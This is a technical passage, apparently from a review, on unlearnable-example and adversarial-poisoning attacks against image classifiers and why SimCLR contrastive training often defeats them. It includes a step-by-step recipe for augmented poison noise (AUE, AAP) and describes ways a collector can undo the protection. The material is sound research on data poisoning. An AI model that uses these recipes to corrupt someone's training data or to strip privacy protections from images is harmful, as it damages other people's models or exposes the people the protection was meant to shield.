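With AP, the network scored below 10% before the refit and 70% after it, so supervised training on AP images also produced useful features and a misleading last layer. Those features kept improving throughout training even though accuracy on clean images stayed low. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to AP's noise, which consists of real features that classifiers use. With AR, useful features appeared in the first epochs and then deteriorated as the network adapted to the synthetic noise.

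When the collector trains with labels on UE-protected images, the encoder learns features that are barely better than random ones, and the class-wise version of UE leaves slightly worse ones. With SimCLR, the encoder is almost as good as one trained on clean images, and a linear probe trained on clean images reaches 91.3% accuracy on its features. This is likely because UE noise removes the supervised loss, which leaves the network little to learn from, but does not remove SimCLR's loss.

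These results also matter to a publisher who cares about privacy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a model with low test accuracy may still hold usable information about the original images.

### Alignment and uniformity gaps

The alignment and uniformity gaps are meant to measure how differently an encoder treats clean and protected images. Wang and colleagues calculate each gap by subtracting the value for protected images from the value for clean ones. Lower values of both measures are better, so a positive gap means the encoder does better on protected images. A positive alignment gap means that two views of a protected image are closer together than two views of a clean one. A positive uniformity gap means that the features of protected images are spread more evenly over the sphere than those of clean images.

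The gaps were calculated for 16 attacks on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 encoder and a linear probe trained on protected images. The table groups the ten attacks that have little effect on SimCLR. The last three rows show attacks that use a contrastive loss; TP combines CP with adversarial poisoning.

| Attack | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weak attacks | 0.01 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.13 | 86.1 to 90.6 |
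| T-AP | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4 |
| UT-AP | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5 |
| SEP | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3 |
| CP | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7 |
| TUE | 0.30 | 0.76 | 48.1 |
| TP | 0.52 | 0.82 | 31.4 |

Across the 16 attacks, SimCLR accuracy correlates with the alignment gap at −0.82 and with the uniformity gap at −0.88, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that an attack's success against contrastive learning is closely tied to large gaps.

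The correlations are less informative than they look because the attacks fall into two clusters. Ten attacks have small gaps and high accuracy, six have larger gaps and low accuracy, and none fall in between. Any quantity that is low in one cluster and high in the other would correlate strongly with accuracy, even if it didn't predict accuracy within either cluster.

The correlations are much weaker when computed separately for each cluster. Among the ten weak attacks, the correlation with accuracy is −0.18 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for the uniformity gap. Among the six effective attacks, the correlations are −0.61 and −0.17. With so few attacks, all four figures could easily be due to chance. SEP has the smallest uniformity gap of the six but the second-lowest accuracy, so the gaps are a poor way to rank attacks that work.

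Tests of a single attack, AUE, give better evidence that accuracy falls gradually as the gaps grow. AUE applies random augmentations to the images while making its noise, and Wang and colleagues tested four augmentation strengths. Across the four settings, the alignment gap rose from 0.14 to 0.21, 0.25 and 0.27, and the uniformity gap from 0.07 to 0.24, 0.28 and 0.34. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.1%, 56.7% and 52.4%. All four accuracies lie in the empty range between the clusters. But these are only four points, and changing the augmentation strength may also change other properties of the noise.

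The gaps also can't detect every difference between clean and protected features, because both measures depend only on distances between features in the same set. If the noise rotated the features of all protected images to another part of the sphere, the distances within the set would stay the same and both gaps would be zero, yet a probe fitted to the protected features could fail completely on clean ones.

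Comparing each protected image with its own clean original avoids this problem. Styborski and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of the two versions, where 1 means that the features point in exactly the same direction. Averaged over seven attacks, the similarity was 0.86 for SimCLR encoders and 0.70 for supervised ones. SimCLR therefore produces more similar features for the two versions, which fits its higher accuracy on clean images. But they also found that on AP data, the SimCLR classifier was still clearly more accurate on protected images than on clean ones, so it relied partly on the noise.

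### Which probe a real collector would use

Wang et al. defend training the linear probe on protected images, arguing that a responsible publisher protects every image before releasing it. He et al. consider a collector who reuses the encoder for a separate task, for which clean images may be available.

The CIFAR-10 experiment trains the probe on 50,000 clean images, the originals of the same images that the publisher protected, which favors the collector. A collector who had all of these originals could ignore the protected copies and reach 91.8% accuracy with SimCLR, or about 95% with supervised training. The 81.5% for AP is therefore best read as a measure of how much useful information the encoder kept.

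A collector with fewer clean images would presumably get somewhat lower accuracy. A ten-class probe on a ResNet-18's 512 features has only 5,130 weights and offsets to learn, so a few thousand labelled images might be enough to fit it reasonably well. The supervised experiment with 5,000 clean images suggests that this is realistic. He et al. tested probes on other datasets, which is closer to the use they describe, but only for CP.

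The collector's access to clean images depends partly on what the publisher wants to protect. Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that similar unprotected images are often available, because publishers can only add noise to their own data. Their example is face recognition, where new photographs of faces are easy to collect. They note that even a small, unlabelled collection that differs somewhat from the protected data can be useful.

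A linear probe trained on clean images, however, needs labelled images from the right classes. Labelled photographs of cats and trucks are easy to find. To recognise a particular person, the collector needs clean photographs of that person, and someone who protects every picture may leave very few. Older pictures and pictures posted by friends could still be online without protection.

A small share of unprotected images is enough to undo most of the protection. Wang and colleagues left 5, 10 or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images unprotected and trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture. The table gives accuracies in percent.

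| Unprotected share | AUE, supervised | AUE, SimCLR | T-AAP, supervised | T-AAP, SimCLR | UT-AAP, supervised | UT-AAP, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 | 52.4 | 9.2 | 39.1 | 29.7 | 32.3 |
| 5% | 75.6 | 69.7 | 82.1 | 76.8 | 84.2 | 74.2 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 74.5 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 89.2 | 79.9 |
| 20% | 87.6 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 83.9 |

When 5% of the images (2,500) are unprotected, SimCLR's accuracy rises by 17 points for AUE, 38 for T-AAP and 42 for UT-AAP. Supervised accuracy rises even more and overtakes SimCLR's for all three attacks, so the collector no longer benefits from switching to SimCLR. AUE holds up best, but a publisher who uses it and misses one image in twenty should still expect the collector to reach about 76% accuracy.

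The clean images are used to train both the encoder and the probe, so they may help either or both. The protected images also seem to help. He et al. trained SimCLR on only the clean part of CIFAR-10 and got 70.6% accuracy with a tenth of the images and 78.6% with a fifth. Adding T-AAP images to the clean tenth gives 82.1%, and adding AUE images gives 74.5%. With a clean fifth, the figures are 85.5% and 79.7%. For a collector who already has some clean images, T-AAP images therefore add 7 to 12 points, while AUE images add only 1 to 4.

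The comparison uses results from two papers, so a difference of about a point means little. It may also understate the benefit of protected images. If He and colleagues used their usual probe, they trained it on all 50,000 clean images, which would raise their figures for small clean sets.

In contrast, adding protected images to clean ones neither helped nor hurt in the supervised experiments by Fowl and colleagues. A publisher who hopes protection will make images worthless to scrape has less reason for confidence if the collector uses SimCLR.

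### Protecting only the images used for the probe

A collector can skip the first round of training by downloading an encoder that someone else trained on clean images. The noise then reaches only the linear classifier. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. They used a ResNet-18 that they trained with SimCLR on clean CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a later version of MoCo.

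They adapted UE to this setting by keeping the encoder fixed and adjusting the noise and the linear classifier together to lower the classification loss. They protected every CIFAR-10 image used to train the classifier. For comparison, they let the collector update the whole network, starting from the downloaded encoder, and quoted the original UE results for networks trained from random weights.

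| What the collector trains | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, UE (%) | ResNet-50, clean (%) | ResNet-50, UE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from random weights | 94.8 | 19.9 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Whole network, from the downloaded encoder | 95.2 | 68.8 | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| Linear probe only | 89.7 | 82.2 | 93.0 | 85.2 |

UE lowers the linear probe's accuracy by less than eight points with either encoder, compared with about 75 points for a network trained from scratch. The publisher in this experiment knew which encoder the collector would use and had its weights. A real publisher usually wouldn't have this information, so the noise would probably lower accuracy even less. When the collector updates the whole network instead of freezing the encoder, UE lowers accuracy by 26 to 29 points, presumably because the network can then learn to respond to the noise.

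These results suggest that a probe loses a lot of accuracy mainly when the encoder was also trained on the noise. That would fit the AP results, where a probe trained on protected images loses far more than eight points. However, Lu and colleagues tested only UE. AP noise is designed to change the predictions of a classifier trained on clean data, so it might reduce the accuracy of a probe on a clean encoder more than UE noise does.

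They also tried attacks that add new images to the probe's training set without changing the existing ones. Their best method first picks weights that would make the linear classifier perform badly, then works out which features would steer training toward those weights. It then alters ordinary photographs until their features match. With the SimCLR encoder, adding 1,500 such images, 3% of the training set, lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.4%, almost as much as adding UE noise to all 50,000 original images did.

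An attack that put no limit on how the images looked reached 60.2% with the same number of added images, but they were visibly noise. With the ImageNet encoder, their best method lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 71.5%. But about 12% of the added images had abnormally large pixel values, and removing those raised accuracy to 85.8%.

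## Why noise that marks the class gives SimCLR a weak shortcut

Noise that reveals the label lets a supervised network lower its loss without learning what is in the picture. SimCLR's loss uses no labels and rewards the encoder for telling images apart, including images of the same class, so noise that only marks the class should help it much less. He et al. attribute the weakness of supervised attacks against contrastive learning to the fact that the noise clusters by class label, while contrastive training doesn't use labels. This explains part of the evidence, but several results don't fit it.

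### Reading the class from the noise

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested whether the noise reveals the class. They gave each noise pattern the label of its image and fitted a linear model, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values, to the noise alone. The model correctly labelled every pattern from UE, DC, NTGA and T-AP, and 91.5% of those from UT-AP. When fitted to the clean images instead, it correctly labelled only 49.9%. The noise from the first four attacks was therefore linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can get every label right, and the noise from UT-AP was close to separable.

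This could have been a side effect of another property that caused the damage. To check, Yu and colleagues made noise containing only a class mark, listed as LSP or SN in the earlier tables. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around the corners, and repeated each coordinate over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The typical change per pixel was 6/255. A supervised ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 13.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for UE and 6.3% for AP. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, even for 100 classes of ImageNet, while UE took almost eight hours.

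A class mark is therefore enough to defeat supervised training, even if it isn't linear. AR noise follows a different rule for each class, and a linear model fits only 42.1% of it, according to Zhu and colleagues' 2026 paper on mutual information. A ResNet-18 still falls to 17.4% accuracy on AR images. But whether a mark works as a shortcut depends on the network. A three-layer network without convolutions reaches 62.0% on AR images, almost the same as the 62.1% it reaches on clean data. Presumably only convolutional layers, which look for small local patterns, can easily detect the rule.

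Zhu, Yu and Gao (2024), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, proved a result about protected images rather than noise alone. Suppose the publisher makes one pattern per class by flipping a fair coin for each of the $d$ pixel values, adding $\epsilon$ for heads and subtracting it for tails. With $N$ images, $C$ classes and pixel values between 0 and 1, the protected dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

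$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

A linear classifier can exploit such patterns by multiplying the image by each class's pattern, value by value, and summing the products to get that class's score. The noise adds $d\epsilon^2$ to the correct class's score. The picture and the other patterns add much less on average, because their products with a random pattern tend to cancel.

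For CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$, the formula gives a number far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, the result becomes positive only when the colour images reach about 290 by 290 pixels. In practice, separability appears in much smaller images. When Zhu, Yu and Gao added random class-wise patterns to CIFAR-10, the classifier described above got 49,963 of the 50,000 protected images right.

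A second theorem covers patterns that are constant within regions of the image, with the number of regions in place of $d$. Neither theorem covers optimised noise such as UE, but experiments show similar results. A linear model fits 99.4% of UE-protected CIFAR-10 images, compared with 48.0% of clean ones. Networks also use the mark when it is available. Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a network on images with sample-wise UE noise, and it classified 99.99% of held-out protected images correctly but only 10.0% of clean images, which is no better than guessing.

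### What a class mark is worth to SimCLR

With ten equally common classes, a supervised classifier that guesses has a loss of $\log 10$, or 2.30. If it can predict the class from the noise, its loss can fall almost to zero.

Suppose InfoNCE is computed on a batch of 512 images, the batch size in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, split equally among ten classes. Two views per image make 1,024 views, so each view has 1,023 candidates, one of which is its true partner. Suppose also that the features are simple codes, so two views have cosine similarity 1 if their codes match and 0 if they differ.

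If the features encode nothing, all 1,023 candidates look the same and the loss is $\log 1023$. If they encode only the class, a view matches all the other views of its class. There are 102.4 views per class on average, so 101.4 candidates match, including the partner, and 921.6 don't. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{class}}=\log\left(101.4+921.6\,e^{-1/\tau}\right).$$

If the features encode the individual image, only the partner matches, and the loss is

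$$\ell_{\text{image}}=\log\left(1+1022\,e^{-1/\tau}\right).$$

| What the features encode | Loss at $\tau=0.5$ | Loss at $\tau=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| The class | 5.42 | 4.68 |
| The individual image | 4.94 | 2.07 |

Reading the class from the noise lowers SimCLR's loss. At temperature 0.5, it provides about three quarters of the possible reduction, and only image-specific features can provide the remaining 0.48. At temperature 0.2, the remainder is 2.61, which is more than the reduction from reading the class. At this lower temperature, an encoder that captures only the class gives the true partner a probability of about 1 in 108, while one that distinguishes individual images gives it about 1 in 8.

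A supervised model can use the class mark instead of the picture, but a SimCLR encoder can still lower its loss by learning about the picture. Once it can tell all the images apart, the class mark adds nothing in this example. Sample-wise UE noise differs between images of the same class, so it could in principle also help to identify individual images, but UE's objective doesn't reward making those differences large or recognisable in two different crops.

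This example illustrates the point but doesn't prove it, because real features don't have similarities of exactly 0 or 1. If the ten class codes pointed as far from each other as possible, for example, the loss for class features at temperature 0.5 would be 5.30 instead of 5.42. The example also ignores image augmentations and doesn't show which features a network learns first.

### Where the account falls short

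Results for LSP noise, the simplest class mark, support this account. The noise contains no information except the class, and Wang and colleagues found that SimCLR reached 90.6% accuracy when trained on data with it, the highest for any of the sixteen attacks they compared.

However, the size of the remainder doesn't predict how much damage the noise does. The remainder is more than five times larger at temperature 0.2 than at 0.5. Yet Wang and colleagues used 0.5, Styborski and colleagues used 0.2, and UE lowered SimCLR's accuracy by about two points in both studies.

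UE noise should be a much better shortcut on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. With a hundred classes, few images in a batch share a class, so knowing the class almost identifies the image. At temperature 0.5, class features would give a loss of 4.99, only 0.05 above the loss for image features. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang found that UE lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.5% to 55.3%, a drop of about eight points, compared with two on CIFAR-10. But in tests by He and colleagues, random noise of the same size lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by five points, so the class mark explains at most three points of the drop.

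The argument also has a gap. The remainder explains why the encoder would learn about the picture, but not why it would leave out the mark, and it could learn both. A linear probe trained on protected images would then probably rely on the mark, which predicts the label perfectly, and fail on clean images. But with UE, SimCLR reaches 89.0% even with a probe trained on protected images, so something must be keeping most of the mark out of the features.

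Supervised contrastive learning helps narrow down what that is. It works like SimCLR, but its loss uses labels and treats all images of the same class as partners. In the example above, features that encode only the class would lower this loss from 6.93 to 5.42, while features that encode only the individual image would lower it by about 0.01. A class mark should therefore be a strong shortcut for this loss. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* gives these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

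| Attack | Supervised (%) | Supervised contrastive (%) | SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.2 |
| UE | 18.5 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| T-AP | 6.9 | 60.6 | 75.3 |
| AUE | 22.2 | 32.8 | 59.0 |

On images protected with UE, supervised contrastive learning is as accurate as SimCLR even though it uses every label, so the absence of labels can't be the main reason that UE fails in this case. Contrastive methods also normally use much stronger image augmentations than ordinary supervised training, which can make the class mark harder to detect. The AUE result supports this explanation. AUE lowers the same supervised loss as UE, but the publisher applies SimCLR-like augmentations while making the noise, and AUE reduces the accuracy of supervised contrastive learning to 32.8%.

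Noise that clusters by class can still harm SimCLR. Class-wise contrastive poisoning adds one pattern per class, chosen to lower a contrastive loss. In experiments by He and colleagues, it reduced SimCLR's accuracy with a clean probe to 68.0%, compared with 91.3% under UE. One shared pattern per class is the tightest clustering possible, so clustering can't be the whole reason that supervised attacks fail against SimCLR.

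The worked example still helps explain this result. At temperature 0.5, a class-wise pattern that survives the augmentations can provide most of the reduction in loss, so it can substantially lower SimCLR's accuracy. Sample-wise contrastive poisoning can also help identify individual images, and it lowered accuracy more, to 44.9%.

### Noise with features of another class

Adversarial poisoning (AP) also marks the class. For example, T-AP pushes all airplanes toward the car class, so car-like noise indicates an airplane, and a linear model can separate the noise by class perfectly. Linear separability therefore can't explain why AP lowers SimCLR's accuracy far more than UE does.

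The content of the mark may explain this. UE noise needn't resemble anything in ordinary photographs, while the AP noise added to airplanes carries features that a classifier uses to recognise real cars. If SimCLR uses some of the same features, an encoder trained on AP images will place protected airplanes closer to clean cars. A probe trained on those images then learns to label that region "airplane" and misclassifies clean images.

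Two experimental results fit this explanation. AP causes much larger gaps between clean and protected features than UE does, and training the probe on clean images recovers much of the accuracy lost under AP. Both results show that AP moves the features of protected images, but not that it moves them toward the class the publisher chose.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against it. Li and colleagues tested how useful the features behind adversarial noise are to different training methods. They adjusted random noise until an ordinary supervised classifier gave it nearly the same internal features as a real photograph. The resulting images look like noise to people but contain what the classifier responds to. They then trained SimCLR and a linear probe on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs. They divided the resulting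 accuracy by the accuracy SimCLR reaches when it trains on ordinary photographs, and called the ratio relative usefulness.

SimCLR's relative usefulness was 0.433 on CIFAR-10 and 0.074 on Tiny-ImageNet, while a supervised network trained on the Tiny-ImageNet version reached 0.645. The paper also gives 0.134 as the lowest value across all four training methods on Tiny-ImageNet, so either that figure or the 0.074 must be wrong, but both are far below 0.645. When Li and colleagues instead used a classifier trained to resist adversarial noise, the images looked like recognisable objects, and SimCLR's relative usefulness was 0.791 and 0.775 on the two datasets.

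SimCLR therefore learns much less than a supervised network from the kind of features that AP adds. It does learn something on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give a ratio of only about 0.11, but very little on Tiny-ImageNet. This difference may help explain why T-AP lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 43 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 7 on Tiny-ImageNet. If SimCLR can't use the features in the noise, they should have little effect on its encoder. However, two datasets are too few to establish the link, and Li and colleagues didn't train on AP images.

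They also found that adversarial noise made against one training method rarely fools a model trained with another. This counts against the idea that supervised networks and SimCLR rely on the same features, but the evidence is less direct than it might seem because the models in that test were not trained on the noise. A collector's SimCLR encoder trains on AP images for hundreds of epochs, so it can learn to respond to features that an encoder trained on clean data would ignore.

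The difference in content plausibly explains why AP affects SimCLR and UE doesn't, but the evidence is indirect. A better test would train SimCLR on T-AP images several times, each with a different target class, and check whether the features of protected airplanes move toward those of the target class. If they moved equally far but in unrelated directions, the borrowed features wouldn't be the cause.

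### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues argue that linear shortcuts do not fully explain why the protections work, even against supervised training, and propose an explanation based on mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are independent. They compare a network's features for clean images, $Z$, with its features for the protected versions, $Z'$. If $I(Z,Z')$ is low, knowing the features of a protected image helps little in predicting those of the original.

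Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, so the estimates here are averages over projections of the features onto many random lines. For a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for UE and 0.587 for AP. Across the attacks, the rank correlation between the drop in mutual information and the drop in supervised accuracy was 0.78. Linear separability was a much weaker predictor of the drop in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.03 for the noise alone and 0.28 for the protected images. Three other ways of estimating mutual information gave different values but a similar overall trend.

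Their theoretical argument is weaker. Under assumptions that include normally distributed features within each class, they prove that

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{protected}}-4I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12 D(Z,Z').$$

$R$ is the classifier's expected error on each kind of image, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of features are. When mutual information falls, the upper limit on the clean error rises, but the error itself may not. For ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, and an error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit is only informative if $I(Z,Z')$ is above about 2.

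The account is compatible with class shortcuts, because a network that detects only the class gives all images of a class nearly the same features, which then reveal little about any particular picture. Zhu and colleagues' own attack, MI-UE, pulls the features of each class together, and a supervised ResNet-18 trained on its images reached only 9.95% accuracy. InfoNCE penalises an encoder for giving different images the same features, so one might expect mutual information to stay high when SimCLR trains on UE images. But Zhu and colleagues measured SimCLR's accuracy and not the mutual information of its features.

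Their measurements from supervised networks don't predict which attacks work against SimCLR. The table lists these measurements next to the SimCLR accuracies from Wang and colleagues, all for CIFAR-10. The linear models were trained without augmentations, and the attacks are ordered by the drop in mutual information. TUE is one of the attacks that use a contrastive loss.

| Attack | Linear fit, noise alone (%) | Linear fit, protected images (%) | Drop in mutual information | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
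|---|---|---|---|---|
| UE | 99.3 | 99.4 | 0.072 | 89.0 |
| REM | 93.0 | 81.5 | 0.083 | 88.6 |
| NTGA | 99.9 | 95.0 | 0.100 | 86.9 |
| TUE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.103 | 48.1 |
| GUE | 98.9 | 99.6 | 0.123 | 88.8 |
| AP | 86.5 | 57.0 | 0.125 | 48.4 (T-AP) |
| AR | 42.1 | 48.1 | 0.150 | 88.8 |

Of the seven attacks, AR causes the largest drop in mutual information but barely affects SimCLR. GUE and AP cause almost equal drops, yet SimCLR's accuracy on them differs by 40 points. Across the seven, the rank correlation between the drop in mutual information and the loss of SimCLR accuracy is only about 0.2. Separability doesn't predict the harm any better. TUE images are perfectly separable and AR images are no more separable than clean ones, but only TUE seriously harms SimCLR.

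Part of the problem may be that the same drop in mutual information doesn't mean the same loss of accuracy under different training methods. With UE, mutual information fell by 0.072 under ordinary supervised training and by 0.073 under adversarial training, but accuracy fell by 70 points under supervised training and by only half a point under adversarial training. A collector who uses SimCLR also changes the training method, so a drop in mutual information measured in a supervised network is weak evidence of how accurate the collector's model will be.

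Zhu and colleagues adapted MI-UE for use against SimCLR by making the noise under stronger, contrastive-style augmentations, in addition to lowering mutual information. SimCLR's accuracy fell to 52.8%.

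## How SimCLR's image augmentations weaken the noise, and attacks built to survive them

The strong image augmentations that SimCLR shares with supervised contrastive learning may destroy UE noise before the encoder can learn from it.

Ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10 uses mild augmentations. Wang and colleagues, for example, pad each image by 4 pixels on every side, crop it to a random 32-by-32 square and mirror some images. This shifts the noise by at most 4 pixels and leaves most of it intact. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can still detect the noise after a shift.

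SimCLR changes the images much more than supervised training usually does. It enlarges random crops to full size, applies colour jitter (random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) and converts some of the crops to greyscale.

### What each augmentation does to the noise

When SimCLR takes a 16-by-16 crop of a CIFAR-10 image and enlarges it to 32 by 32, three quarters of the noise is lost. Enlarging the remaining quarter widens a two-pixel stripe to four pixels and smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels. The second view usually comes from a different crop, so it contains a different part of the noise at a different scale. A pattern that repeats across the whole image can survive these changes, but a single recoloured pixel near the edge will often be missing from one or both views.

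Colour jitter mainly hides marks that slightly change the tint or brightness of the whole image. Noise within the usual limit changes a colour value by at most 8, while a 10% increase in brightness changes a value of 128 by about 13. A fine texture survives better because jitter changes neighbouring pixels in much the same way, so most of the contrast between them remains.

Grayscale replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with a weighted sum:

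$$\text{grey}=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B.$$

Suppose the noise forms stripes by adding 8 to red and subtracting 4 from green, with the signs reversed in every other stripe. A network can easily detect these stripes in colour. In the grey image, the stripes change the brightness by only $0.299\times8-0.587\times4\approx0.04$, so they almost disappear. Noise that adds 8 to all three colours keeps its full strength because the grayscale weights sum to 1. Grayscale therefore removes patterns that exist only as colour differences and keeps patterns in brightness.

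The original SimCLR turns about one view in five grey, so in about 32% of pairs, one view is grey and the other is in colour. An encoder that responds to the coloured stripes would give these two views different features, which would raise the contrastive loss. Training therefore discourages the encoder from using the stripes, even though most views still contain them.

### Strong augmentations in supervised training

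A collector can use strong augmentations and still train with labels. In *Armor* (2025), data augmentation alone raised the accuracy of a model trained on unlearnable examples from 21.3% to 66.1%.

Styborski and colleagues trained a supervised model with SimCLR-style augmentations on ImageNet-100, which helps separate the effect of the augmentations from the effect of the contrastive loss. The results below are all for a ResNet-18. The UE and AP rows use a fifth of the training images.

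| Attack | Supervised, mild augmentations (%) | Supervised, SimCLR-style augmentations (%) | SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 75.5 | 71.0 |
| OPS | 51.0 | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| LSP, at 16/255 | 6.6 | 49.3 | 62.1 |
| REM | 14.2 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| UE | 6.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |
| CUDA | 6.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| AP | 8.2 | 16.5 | 41.8 |

Strong augmentations alone provide 64 to 77% of the accuracy that a collector gains against LSP, REM and UE by switching from ordinary supervised training to SimCLR. They provide all of the gain against OPS but only a quarter of it against AP, so most of SimCLR's advantage against AP must come from something else, probably its loss function.

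The features of the protected images also suggest that the loss matters. The average cosine similarity between two images of the same class was 0.78 under ordinary supervised training, 0.79 when SimCLR-style augmentations were added, and 0.47 under SimCLR. Styborski and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss, rather than the augmentations, makes the encoder represent individual images. This is compatible with the accuracy results, since augmentations can hide a class mark, while the contrastive loss trains the encoder to represent the picture even when the mark remains visible.

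They also suspect that methods that rely on cropping have limited effect because most noise covers the whole image, so every crop contains some of it. Their tests of Cutout, which erases a random square from each training image, support this. On CIFAR-10, Cutout raised supervised accuracy on OPS images from 27.2% to 65.1%, but only from 32.5% to 36.2% on UE images. Accuracy on AP images fell slightly.

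### Making noise under SimCLR's augmentations

If supervised attacks fail because of SimCLR's augmentations, a publisher should be able to fix the attacks by applying the same augmentations while making the noise. Wang and colleagues tried this with both UE and AP, keeping the supervised losses but replacing the mild augmentations with SimCLR's.

Their version of UE is called augmented unlearnable examples (AUE). Write $\pi$ for a random augmentation. The objective is

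$$\min_{\delta}\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(\pi(x+\delta)),y)\big].$$

On CIFAR-10, the publisher makes AUE noise as follows:

1. Start with no noise and an untrained ResNet-18.
2. Train the classifier on 391 batches of 128 images, about one pass through the dataset. Add the current noise to each image first, then augment the result.
3. Freeze the classifier and go through another 391 batches. For each batch, take five PGD steps of 0.8/255 that lower the loss on the correct labels. Draw new augmentations at every step and keep the noise within 8/255.
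4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 60 epochs, then publish the images with the noise but without the augmentations.

In step 3, the publisher must be able to differentiate the augmentations, so that the gradient shows how each original pixel affects the loss on the augmented image. Following this gradient steers the noise toward patterns that survive augmentation. For example, when an augmentation turns the image grey, the loss depends only on a weighted sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so their gradients all have the same sign. PGD uses only the sign, so until one value reaches the limit, each step changes all three equally and adds a pattern in brightness.

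Augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) has two stages. The publisher first trains a classifier on clean images under strong augmentations for 40 epochs:

$$f^*\in\arg\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(\pi(x)),y)\big].$$

The publisher then freezes this classifier and takes 250 PGD steps of 0.08/255 on each image, again with a new augmentation at every step. The targeted version, T-AAP, lowers the loss for the next class in the list:

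$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f^*(\pi(x+\delta)),y+1)\big].$$

The untargeted version, UT-AAP, raises the loss for the correct class instead.

SimCLR reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images protected with UE and 52.4% with AUE. With adversarial poisoning, it reached 48.4% for T-AP and 39.1% for T-AAP. The encoder was a ResNet-18 and the linear probe was trained on protected images, as in all the AUE and AAP results below. Training the probe on clean images recovers some of the accuracy.

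### Which augmentations matter

Wang and colleagues control the strength of the crop, jitter and grayscale with one setting, $s$, from 0 to 1. Raising $s$ from 0 to 0.6 for AUE on CIFAR-10 lowers SimCLR's accuracy from 83.5% to 52.4%, and more than half of the drop comes between 0 and 0.2. They stopped at 0.6 because very strong augmentations can weaken the protection on CIFAR-10, but they used 1.0 for AUE on the other datasets.

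They also switched on each of the three augmentations separately while making the noise. The collector's augmentations stayed the same, so the table shows how well each kind of noise works against ordinary SimCLR.

| Crop | Jitter | Grayscale | SimCLR accuracy, AUE (%) | SimCLR accuracy, T-AAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 83.5 | 52.3 |
| Off | Off | On | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| Off | On | Off | 79.4 | 52.9 |
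| On | Off | Off | 88.7 | 44.9 |
| Off | On | On | 60.8 | 51.4 |
| On | Off | On | 56.2 | 42.2 |
| On | On | Off | 87.7 | 44.8 |
| On | On | On | 52.4 | 39.1 |

Grayscale matters most for AUE. Adding it lowers SimCLR's accuracy by 19 to 35 points, depending on which other augmentations are on. Cropping strengthens the protection when grayscale is on but weakens it when grayscale is off, perhaps because the noise can then still depend on colour, which SimCLR removes.

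For T-AAP, cropping lowers SimCLR's accuracy by 7 to 12 points, and grayscale alone has almost no effect. This makes sense if adversarial noise already survives grayscale. When Wang and colleagues converted T-AP images to grayscale before supervised training, accuracy was 11.4%, compared with 9.5% in colour.

The first row also shows that augmentations don't explain the whole difference between UE and AUE. With all three off, AUE lowers SimCLR's accuracy to 83.5%, 5.5 points below UE, so other differences in implementation must matter too. Comparing T-AAP with T-AP, however, understates the effect of strong augmentations. Without them, T-AAP is about four points weaker than T-AP, so they improve it by 13 points rather than 9.

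AUE noise varies more sharply from pixel to pixel than UE noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that grayscale suppresses slowly varying noise, so attacks on contrastive learning have to use finer patterns. However, grayscale doesn't remove slow variation in brightness, so this explanation works only if slowly varying noise carries its signal mainly in colour.

### Why a supervised loss can stand in for InfoNCE

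AUE and AAP never compute a contrastive loss. To explain why they work against SimCLR anyway, Wang and colleagues trained a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR's augmentations and measured both the supervised loss and the contrastive loss, InfoNCE, during training. As the supervised loss fell, InfoNCE fell too.

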